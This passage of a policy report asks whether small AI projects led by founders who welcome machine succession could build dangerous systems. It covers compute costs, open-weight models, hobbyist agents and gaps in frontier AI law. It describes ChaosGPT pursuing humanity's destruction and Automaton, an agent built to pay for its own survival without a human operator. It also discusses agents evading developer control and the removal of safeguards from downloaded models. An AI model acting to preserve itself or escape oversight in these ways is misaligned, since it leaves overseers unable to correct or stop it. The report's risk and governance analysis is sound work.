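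A new cell joins a body rather than replacing it, so the image suggests coexistence. Appearing in a series about worthy successors does not make Shear a successionist either. But the image could affect how a company approaches alignment. Healthy cells limit their own growth and respond to their neighbors without outside command. A developer following this model might train agents to cooperate within a group and put less effort into making them obey a human operator. The agents might then behave well even when unobserved, but if the training failed, people would need the off switch that a more traditional developer would have built.

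This is the clearest example here of how an opinion about machines' place in the world could change safety work. But the image is compatible with many training methods, including some with strict human control, and finding out which ones Softmax uses would require examining its experiments.

### Very small projects

NDEYSS, the GitHub project that planned a new race of beings and digital copies of human minds, had no institution behind it, so its founder probably had no investors or board to satisfy. The founder's values seem to have determined the goal completely, since few people would set out to create a race of beings unless they thought its existence would be good. But nobody knows how to copy a mind, so those values had little chance to affect a finished product.

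AGI Laboratory also had transhumanist goals, but its team actively worked on safety and had studied how to treat sentient machines. A developer who cares about machines' welfare may therefore care about safety as well.

In the 2020 inventory, Fitzgerald and colleagues found active or moderate engagement with safety in 11 of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was humanitarian, and in 4 of the 11 whose only stated goal was intellectual. We would expect this difference if founders' values affected safety work, but the rates would have been almost equal if two more of the intellectual projects had engaged with safety. Companies tended to state humanitarian goals and universities intellectual ones, so the difference might also come from the type of institution. Developers who want to look responsible can also mention both humanity and safety on their websites without doing much about either.

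The table gives the main features of these projects and a judgment about whether each depends on the founder's view of humanity's future.

| Design or plan | Reason given | Likely to be the same if the founder opposed succession? |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Lab: learning that never stops | The world is too complex to learn in advance | Yes |
| Oak Lab: agents that set their own smaller goals | Programmers cannot foresee the concepts an agent will need | Yes |
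| Oak Lab: a trillion parameters on 20 watts | Efficiency | Yes |
| Keen: a prototype with a young child's general intelligence | To work out how intelligence and learning operate | Yes |
| SingularityNET: open code | Access for everyone | Probably |
| Softmax: AGI as a new cell in living tissue | Machines can become part of a larger living system | Unclear |
| NDEYSS: a new race of beings | The beings are the goal | Probably not, although the goal is transhumanist |

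### Why different founders may build similar systems

Founders who want to build something expensive soon need investors, who want a return and can replace a founder or refuse to provide more money. In a Stanford summary of the research on young technology firms, Rigoglioso (2007) reports that some entrepreneurs switched to stricter management under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Investors who can change how a founder manages employees can probably also demand a product that customers will buy.

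Customers also give a successionist who needs revenue a reason to make obedient agents, because few businesses would pay for an agent that ignored its instructions to develop its own potential. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the big laboratories are too locked into their products to try a method whose results would be worse at first. Oak Lab is free to try such a method because it does not yet have a product like that to protect, but it may lose some of that freedom if it acquires one.

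Technical limits also narrow developers' choices. Every developer who wants continual learning has to prevent a network from losing old knowledge when it learns something new. Sutton proposes giving each connection its own learning rate, so that most barely change, and continually adding new units with random settings. A developer who opposed machine succession would face the same problem and might well adopt the same remedy if it worked. According to The Next Web, LeCun and Silver also think machines should learn from experience as children do.

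Staff can restrain a founder too, by objecting, leaving or telling outsiders. This check is weaker in a company that hires only people who already agree with its founders. Javed says everyone Oak Lab hires "has to come to see what we see", and he expects the team to grow slowly to perhaps a dozen people. He means agreement about research, but people chosen because they agree about research may be less likely to argue about other things.

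A founder's values are unlikely to have a strong effect on the systems built by a company with demanding investors and many customers. These outside pressures are much weaker in a project that a wealthy founder pays for or that one person runs at home, and a size threshold would exempt many such projects. Outside pressure also does the least to make founders act alike in safety work. Customers will notice if an agent fails at its job, but they may never learn that its developer skipped a test for rare and catastrophic behavior.

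### Evidence that would show an effect

A handful of cases cannot show that successionism causes anything, because the founders also differ in their scientific training, their money and the problems they chose. Comparing more projects would not help much. Suppose 4 of the 72 leaders in the 2020 inventory were successionists. The most striking pattern possible would be that none of their projects showed any engagement with safety. But 42 of the 72 projects showed none, so chance alone would produce that pattern about 11 percent of the time, which is too often for it to be convincing.

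Records of particular decisions would be more informative. If a founder rejected a working method for shutting down the company's agents on the ground that the agents deserved to continue, minutes recording that decision would be strong evidence. So would a founder's refusal, for a similar reason, to pay for a cheap safety test that the company's engineers had recommended. Investigators would also need to look for counterexamples, such as a successionist founder who delayed a release to make sure the agent was safe.

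Researchers could also compare a company's safety spending and release terms before and after its founder came to accept succession, or left and was replaced by someone who rejected it. They would have to rule out other causes of any difference, such as a new investor or a more capable system that needed more testing. Agreeing in advance on what to measure would stop them from picking whichever change fitted their theory.

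Researchers could test part of the process by giving several hundred AI engineers the same description of a new agent and asking them to plan its testing and release on a fixed budget. They would randomly assign each engineer a mission statement from an imaginary founder who wants either to build tools that people control or to create humanity's successor. If the engineers given the successor mission budgeted less for shutdown mechanisms, that would show that a founder's declared values can affect safety work through the staff. The experiment would not show what real founders do when they overrule their engineers, so researchers would still need the companies' own records.

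## Whether a small project could build a dangerous system

A founder willing to accept the loss of human control could cause it only with a system powerful enough to take control. A small project could train a frontier model from scratch, adapt a model that a larger company has published or rents out, or find a new method that needs far less compute. Small projects cannot currently afford to train frontier models. They can easily adapt existing ones, but this gives them roughly the capabilities the largest companies had several months earlier. Nobody knows whether or when someone will find a method that needs far less compute.

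### The price of a frontier model

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with chips and staff as the biggest expenses. Growth has since sped up to 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

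These figures leave out the experiments a company runs to decide what to train. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs for released models. A follower who learns what worked could skip many of the failed experiments. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, also spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai did not. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

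Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised would last less than a month. A team of five with ordinary funding could not compete at that level of spending.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

A small project may not need the world's best model, because it could wait until an ability that once cost hundreds of millions of dollars costs much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold each year, thanks to better algorithms and training data. The 80 percent range is wide, from twofold to fiftyfold, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and few benchmarks stay useful for long.

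Other estimates are both higher and lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three, which imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, which is closer to a small project's situation. It estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how the data are averaged.

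Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation works well for catching up with existing models, but someone has to train the larger model first.

### How a new ability reaches a small budget

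*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of what happens as training gets cheaper. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*) operations, where *f<sub>h</sub>* depends on the price of hardware. Those operations yield a performance of *p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*)), where *f<sub>a</sub>* depends on the quality of the algorithms. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Anyone who keeps investing the same amount also gets better performance (the performance effect).

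Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a "Capability X" that appears once a model performs well enough. At first nobody can afford it. Then a large investor can, followed by a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By the time the individual can afford it, the large investor has something much better. In this example, access can become widespread while the largest developers keep a commanding lead.

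To see how long the process might take, suppose that the training run for Capability X costs *C* = $500 million today and that its cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. A project with a budget of *B* can afford it after *t* years, where *C*/*g<sup>t</sup>* = *B*, so

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *g*.

Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. Its best guess is that software adds a tenfold gain each year, so the cost falls by a yearly factor *g* of 10 × 1.49, or about 15. A company with $1 million needs the cost to fall 500-fold, which takes ln 500 / ln 14.9, or about 2.3 years. The table gives results for other budgets and for both ends of Epoch AI's range.

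| Budget for the training run | Years if software improves 2-fold a year | Years if 10-fold | Years if 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $1 million | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| $50,000 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

If the large investor's training budget grows 3.5-fold a year, it will spend about $9 billion on a training run by the time the small company reaches Capability X. It would then be outspending the small company by about 9,000 to 1, up from 500 to 1 today.

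The small company would probably have to wait longer than the table suggests, because some improvements help large developers more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. These experiments were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold at the size of real models. If it does, a developer with a small training budget gets only part of the improvement that researchers measure at the frontier. Large companies also keep many of their best methods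 secret.

Pilz and colleagues mention exceptions that favor small developers. Some specialized scientific models need very little compute, so a dangerous one might not appear at the largest companies first. And if an ability reaches a point where more compute adds nothing useful, the leader's advantage shrinks as others catch up. A large company might then have no better model to defend against everyone else's. For most general abilities, though, Pilz and colleagues' model supports watching the largest investors first, and they recommend this "at least for a time".

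### Pooling computers over the internet

Volunteers could also combine their computers, which would make a project harder to oversee. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centers are easy to detect and that few organizations own them, whereas neither is true of computers scattered across the internet.

Slow connections are the main technical obstacle. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years. A technique called DiLoCo lets each computer work alone for up to 500 steps before comparing results with the others. This cuts communication 500-fold with little loss of quality, though the loss grows with the number of participants. With 10,000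 participants, a project might need six times as much compute as a data center to get the same result.

The largest models trained on computers linked over the internet have used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The computation used by these projects has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they can find enough computers. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days at its peak, enough to match GPT-4 but not the models of 2025. Bitcoin's network shows that paying people can attract much more hardware than relying on volunteers. Epoch AI still thinks it unlikely that internet projects will reach the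 frontier this decade.

A secretive group of five would gain little from this approach, because recruiting thousands of strangers would make the project hard to hide. It suits an open movement better. If such a movement tried to build humanity's successor this way, officials would have no single data center to close.

Training over the internet is better suited to improving an existing model than to building one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into generating trial answers, which separate computers can do while exchanging little data. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

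### Adapting someone else's model

Anyone can avoid the cost of training a model from scratch by downloading an open-weight one. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The real lag may be longer, because *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

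*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the leading open-weight model in mid-2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed at hacking like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 steps. By October, Z.ai had released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, so the gap does not seem to be closing steadily.

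The largest open-weight models need more than a home computer, but smaller ones are not far behind in ability. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that fits on Apple's most expensive laptop, whose memory stayed the same throughout. The best model's score on a general index of ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. These scores are for uncompressed models, and the versions that run on the laptop do slightly worse. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

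A small project can therefore run a very capable system for the price of a computer. It can also remove the safeguards, which hardly hindered AISI's tests. A project can rent a more capable closed model, but the company that owns the model can monitor its customers and cut them off.

This is already enough for serious misuse. Whether it is enough for a takeover depends on what the frontier models of several months ago could have done without safeguards. If they could not have taken control from humanity, a copy with similar abilities probably can't either, whatever its new owner wants. If a future frontier model could, its developer would face the problem first, and everyone else would have a few months before a downloadable model caught up. These measurements suggest that this delay, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer, is short.

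Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A critic quoted in the article argues that a hospital can't change its defenses in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics. Both points are fair, and organizations with good engineers are better off in both respects than those without.

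### What hobbyists' agents have done

The first well-known attempt to turn a rented model against humanity was ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer used Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of actions, to run an agent whose goals included destroying humanity. The agent searched the web for information about weapons, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. The programmer may have meant it as a joke or a warning. The agent failed because the underlying model was not capable enough, and hobbyists can now download far better ones.

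By 2026, people were trying to build agents that could support themselves. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026) describes the launch of Automaton, which its developer, Conway Research, presents as an AI that earns the money to keep itself running by selling products, trading on prediction markets and telephoning businesses. Its creator, who goes by Sigil, calls it a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" and says that if it cannot pay for its computer, "it stops existing". The code is open, so anyone can run a copy.

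These claims come from the product's maker, and an independent audit of an Automaton's earnings and costs would be much better evidence. In practice, self-supporting agents still depend on people. Somebody usually provides the starting money, and an agent can get stuck when a company insists on a phone call with a human. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on agents that would earn enough to cover their own costs and copy themselves between cloud providers, presents such agents as the direction of current trends. It describes users' attempts to make money from agents through trading and freelance work as experiments.

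COAI Research's *Position* discusses Automaton as a risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit. An agent that can pay its own bills and has nobody responsible for it can be hard to stop even if it isn't brilliant. But it rents computers from companies that can close its account, and an agent with modest abilities would struggle to keep finding new hosts. Automaton is better evidence of what some hobbyists want than of what they can do. Its creator set out to remove the human operator, whom a more cautious developer would have kept.

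### A method that needs far less compute

Small models have done surprisingly well on some reasoning tests. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by cleaning up the training data rather than inventing a new kind of AI. The laptop comparison includes a model with 27 billion parameters that scores one point below a model with 284 billion. Both results show that developers can make small models much more capable than they used to. They do not show that a small team could have produced these models, since a model with few parameters can still take a lot of data, compute and expertise to train.

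In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning with colored grids, and 8 percent in the harder ARC-AGI-2, scores that beat several large language models of the time. One person with a good idea can evidently outperform a large company on a particular problem. However, her network only solves the kinds of puzzle it was trained on. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so it lacks the breadth that makes AGI worrying.

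Projects that aim for the efficiency of the brain have achieved less. Oak Lab's first research post describes a way for a network to tell useful signals from noise. The standard training method adjusts all of a network's parameters in response to each error, so the network partly learns the noise. Sutton and Javed's method gives credit only to signals that help to predict something, and The Next Web reports that in their tests it found the real pattern where the standard method failed. The result is promising, but it addresses a narrow problem and is still very far from an agent with a trillion parameters running on 20 watts.

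The best reason to take this path seriously is that the human brain exists. Estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude, but a rough guess is the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, it would do about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 20 years, no more than the largest training runs on internet data. An H100 chip works at about the same speed, so doing that many operations would take about 175,000 chip-hours, or $350,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

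If developers knew how to make an AI learn as efficiently as a child, a small company could probably afford to train one with an adult's general abilities. The calculation doesn't estimate how long it will take to discover the method, and it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the child's brain. But it makes it hard to argue that AGI must always require an enormous data center.

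### Five people with AI researchers

AI that does AI research could shorten the time before a small project can build a dangerous system. In March, Fortune (2026) described "autoresearch", a system in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run experiments on a small language model. When he applied the 20 changes it had found to a somewhat larger model, training became 11 percent faster. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same system overnight on his company's data and reported a 19 percent improvement after 37 experiments. These gains are useful, but they fall well short of a discovery that would let a small team overtake Anthropic.

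The larger worry is recursive self-improvement. Researchers describe its strength with a number *r*, where each doubling of total research effort raises efficiency by a factor of 2<sup>*r*</sup>. Automated research would keep accelerating if *r* is above 1 and gradually slow down if it is below 1. Existing estimates lie on both sides of 1.

Epoch AI is inclined to think that a shortage of compute would prevent the most extreme acceleration. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Researchers must run large experiments to find out which ones hold up, and adding AI researchers does not reduce the compute those experiments need.

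Suppose a project needs six months of thinking and programming and four months of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project still takes 4.6 months, a little over twice as fast as before. A team of five would gain the labor of a much bigger staff, which matters because staff are among the largest costs of frontier AI, but it would have no more computing power than before. A large company can use more of the same AI researchers and run far more experiments.

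This argument is convincing for a team that wants to catch up by ordinary means, but weaker for one looking for a method that needs little compute. If the finished system is meant to run on a few chips, the team can test it at full size on a few chips and doesn't need to know whether the results would hold at a thousand times the scale. Its main shortage is ideas, which AI agents might supply. A large company could run the same search with more agents and would probably succeed first if it tried, but it might not try very hard because, as Javed argues, the big laboratories are tied to the methods behind their current products.

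A small team is most likely to produce something unprecedented in the areas where its chances are hardest to estimate. Such a team would also attract little attention, because it would not need to buy a computing cluster, recruit volunteers or publish anything before it succeeded.

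## What laws and private controls reach a small project today

This section uses a hypothetical laboratory in San Francisco to show which rules apply to a small project. The laboratory has five staff, $3 million from investors and 64 rented Nvidia H100 chips. It trains language models and, like Oak Lab, hopes one day to build an agent that learns continually. Its founder thinks machines should eventually take over from people, but none of the rules below depends on that opinion.

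### What 64 chips can do

Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a well-run project might get 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second from each H100 instead of the full 10<sup>15</sup>. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so in a year one chip does

4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations,

and 64 chips do about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

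The main duties in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and South Korea start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One chip would need about 7,900 years to do that many, and the laboratory would need 124 years. To finish within a year, it would have to rent 7,900 chips for 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put H100 rental at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which would raise the cost to about $205 million. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, so a customer without a good contract might pay nearly $245 million.

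| Operations | Where the figure matters | Time on 64 chips | Rent at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 45 days | $205,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU presumption of "systemic risk" | 12 years | $20 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California, New York and South Korea | 124 years | $205 million |

The laboratory could train faster by using less precise numbers, since an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Even then, it would need about 60 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its 64 chips cost $1.65 million a year, more than half of what it has raised.

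### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

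Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. More demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Every three months, they must normally also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

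The imaginary laboratory has none of these duties, and it could not easily acquire them by adapting someone else's model. The law counts the computing power used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a model the laboratory downloaded and fine-tuned might qualify as a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. Someone who briefly fine-tunes a very large open-weight model therefore seems to fall outside the law, although no court has confirmed this reading.

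The revenue test would also exempt a much richer start-up, Safe Superintelligence, from publishing a risk plan if it trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations before it sold anything. It would have to publish the short report only once it made the model available to others. Even before then, it would have to report a serious incident.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is an awkward fit for a developer who welcomes succession. It covers a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A developer who deliberately set an agent free could argue that the agent had not evaded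 anyone's control. If the agent then killed people, the state could rely on the clause about crimes committed without oversight, but only after the deaths had occurred.

California's legislators knew they were leaving small developers out. They wrote into the law that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation might then be necessary. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. However, those recommendations must keep the definitions focused on the frontier and on "well-resourced" developers, so the yearly review is unlikely to extend the law to a laboratory with 64 chips.

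### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that most of the amendments copy California's law, including its thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue. New York is stricter on some points. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million, compared with $1 million in California.

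*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Legislature, 2026) defines "person" to include an individual, so a programmer working alone could be a frontier developer in New York. Lone programmers fall outside the law only because nobody trains a large enough model at home. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research of any size.

The amendments removed the original act's coverage of models made by distillation, its requirement for yearly independent audits, and its ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. None of these provisions would have reached the imaginary laboratory, even if it had distilled models, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The loss of the release ban matters more for large companies. Neither state's frontier law now forbids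 a developer to release a model because it is too dangerous.

The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking power that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. The department can consider further reporting requirements, but it would probably need new legislation to impose them on a developer below 10<sup>26</sup>, because the act itself sets that threshold.

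### State laws without a compute threshold

A less famous California law requires anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians to post documentation about the data used to train it, according to CalMatters's record of SB 53. It would apply to the laboratory's language models, and to a hobbyist's, as soon as the public could use them. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block what appears to be the same law and lost. California is asking an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Readers can learn from the documentation what data a model was trained on, but not whether anyone tested the model for dangerous behavior.

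Texas has banned the development of AI that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The ban has no size threshold, but it concerns AI that persuades people to do harm and would not obviously cover a system designed to act on its own.

### The federal position

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would apply to laboratories of any size, is still a bill.

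Much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House has also urged Congress to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June 2026. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, states could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

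The draft would not change the imaginary laboratory's federal duties, because its new requirements apply to large developers. But for three years it would stop California from passing the additional law on small developers that the state's legislators said they might need. If the compute needed for a given ability really falls tenfold a year, it would fall a thousandfold in that time.

By September the two parties had not reached consensus and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The state laws remain in force until Congress or a court overrides them.

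### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller projects than the American laws do. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

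The laboratory would pass that figure in 45 days, for about $205,000. If it then offered its language model to customers in Europe, it would have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because it has no office in the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative there.

Two exemptions could reduce a small developer's obligations. The act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, or to models that exist only for scientific research. Developers who publish a model's parameters under a free and open license can also skip the documentation and the representative, though they must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary. The act therefore requires less paperwork for an open release, even though a developer cannot recall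 a model once its parameters are public.

Fine-tuning seldom triggers these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. To reach that threshold for a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the laboratory would have to run all its chips for about 15 months.

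The duties that deal with catastrophe apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

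This power is the closest thing in force to what Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously suggested, a duty triggered by dangerous capabilities. If five people built something as capable as a frontier model, European officials could impose the same duties on them as on OpenAI. But the officials would first have to find out about the model. The exemption for research before release also protects a project that never offers its system to anyone, and a developer who planned to hand power to a machine might have no interest in selling it.

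### China and South Korea

China's 2023 measures on generative AI have no compute threshold and apply to anyone who offers a generative service to the public in mainland China, so a start-up has the same basic duties as Alibaba. If a service could influence public opinion, as almost any chatbot can, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures deal largely with content, privacy and discrimination. They exempt organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public, so they would not cover the imaginary laboratory unless it launched a product there.

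South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A government decree applies the Act's main safety duties to systems that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and meet further conditions. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. Smaller companies have other duties, such as telling users when they are dealing with generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would be a minor expense even for a five-person company, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

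### An agent that never finishes training

If the laboratory stops making language models and builds its continually learning agent, the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit much less well. Both laws apply only to a foundation model, which must be "trained on a broad data set", designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. An agent that starts with almost no human knowledge and learns from whatever happens to it is certainly meant to be general, but it is less clear that it has a data set. The company might say that the agent instead has experiences, which come one at a time and which it may never store.

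A regulator could reply that a stream of camera images is data whether or not anyone keeps it, and that legislators plainly meant to include the most capable systems. A judge might well agree, but these laws carry penalties, and judges are often reluctant to interpret such laws broadly. Legislators could settle the question by adding "or experience" to the definition.

The compute count is harder to fix. Both laws add up the original training run and the later modifications that "the developer applies" to a model, but a continually learning agent modifies itself, often while a customer is using it. Suppose the company grows until it rents out 10,000 copies, each learning on its own H100 and sharing what it learns with the others. Together they would do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine and a half months. If the law counts all of that learning, the company becomes a frontier developer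 without starting a large training run. The total might always stay tiny if the law counts only what the company did before release.

The heavier duties might not apply even on the first reading. Renting 10,000 chips would cost about $260 million a year, so the company could make a good profit with revenue below $500 million.

Frontier developers must also publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a model. If an agent changes every day, someone would have to decide which days' changes are substantial enough to require a new report.

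European law covers continually learning agents somewhat better. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model mentions training on a large amount of data only as an example, so an agent could qualify by its abilities alone. If a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, continues to learn after release, its developers must also guard against feedback loops in which its biased outputs become its future inputs. But the rule of thumb about 10<sup>23</sup> operations is for models that produce language, images or video, and an agent that controls a robot may not produce any of these. The act's preamble also describes training compute as the computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", which leaves out most of the computation a continually learning agent does.

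None of this affects the laboratory while it has 64 chips, because that puts it far below the American thresholds under any interpretation, but the gaps would matter if its method worked.

### Negligence and defective products

Ordinary liability law applies to developers of any size. In most legal systems, people can sue a developer for negligence if it owed them a duty of care and its failure to take reasonable precautions harmed them. If a laboratory released an untested agent onto the internet and the agent deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would have a strong case.

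The claimants would still have to prove what went wrong inside a system that its own developers may not understand. California passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, by the count in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One of them prevents people who develop, modify or use an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. That law applies to a hobbyist as much as to Google, and it is particularly relevant to a developer who wants machines to act for themselves.

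The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A maker that still controls the product's software cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose only after sale. These provisions fit a continually learning agent better than anything in the frontier AI laws.

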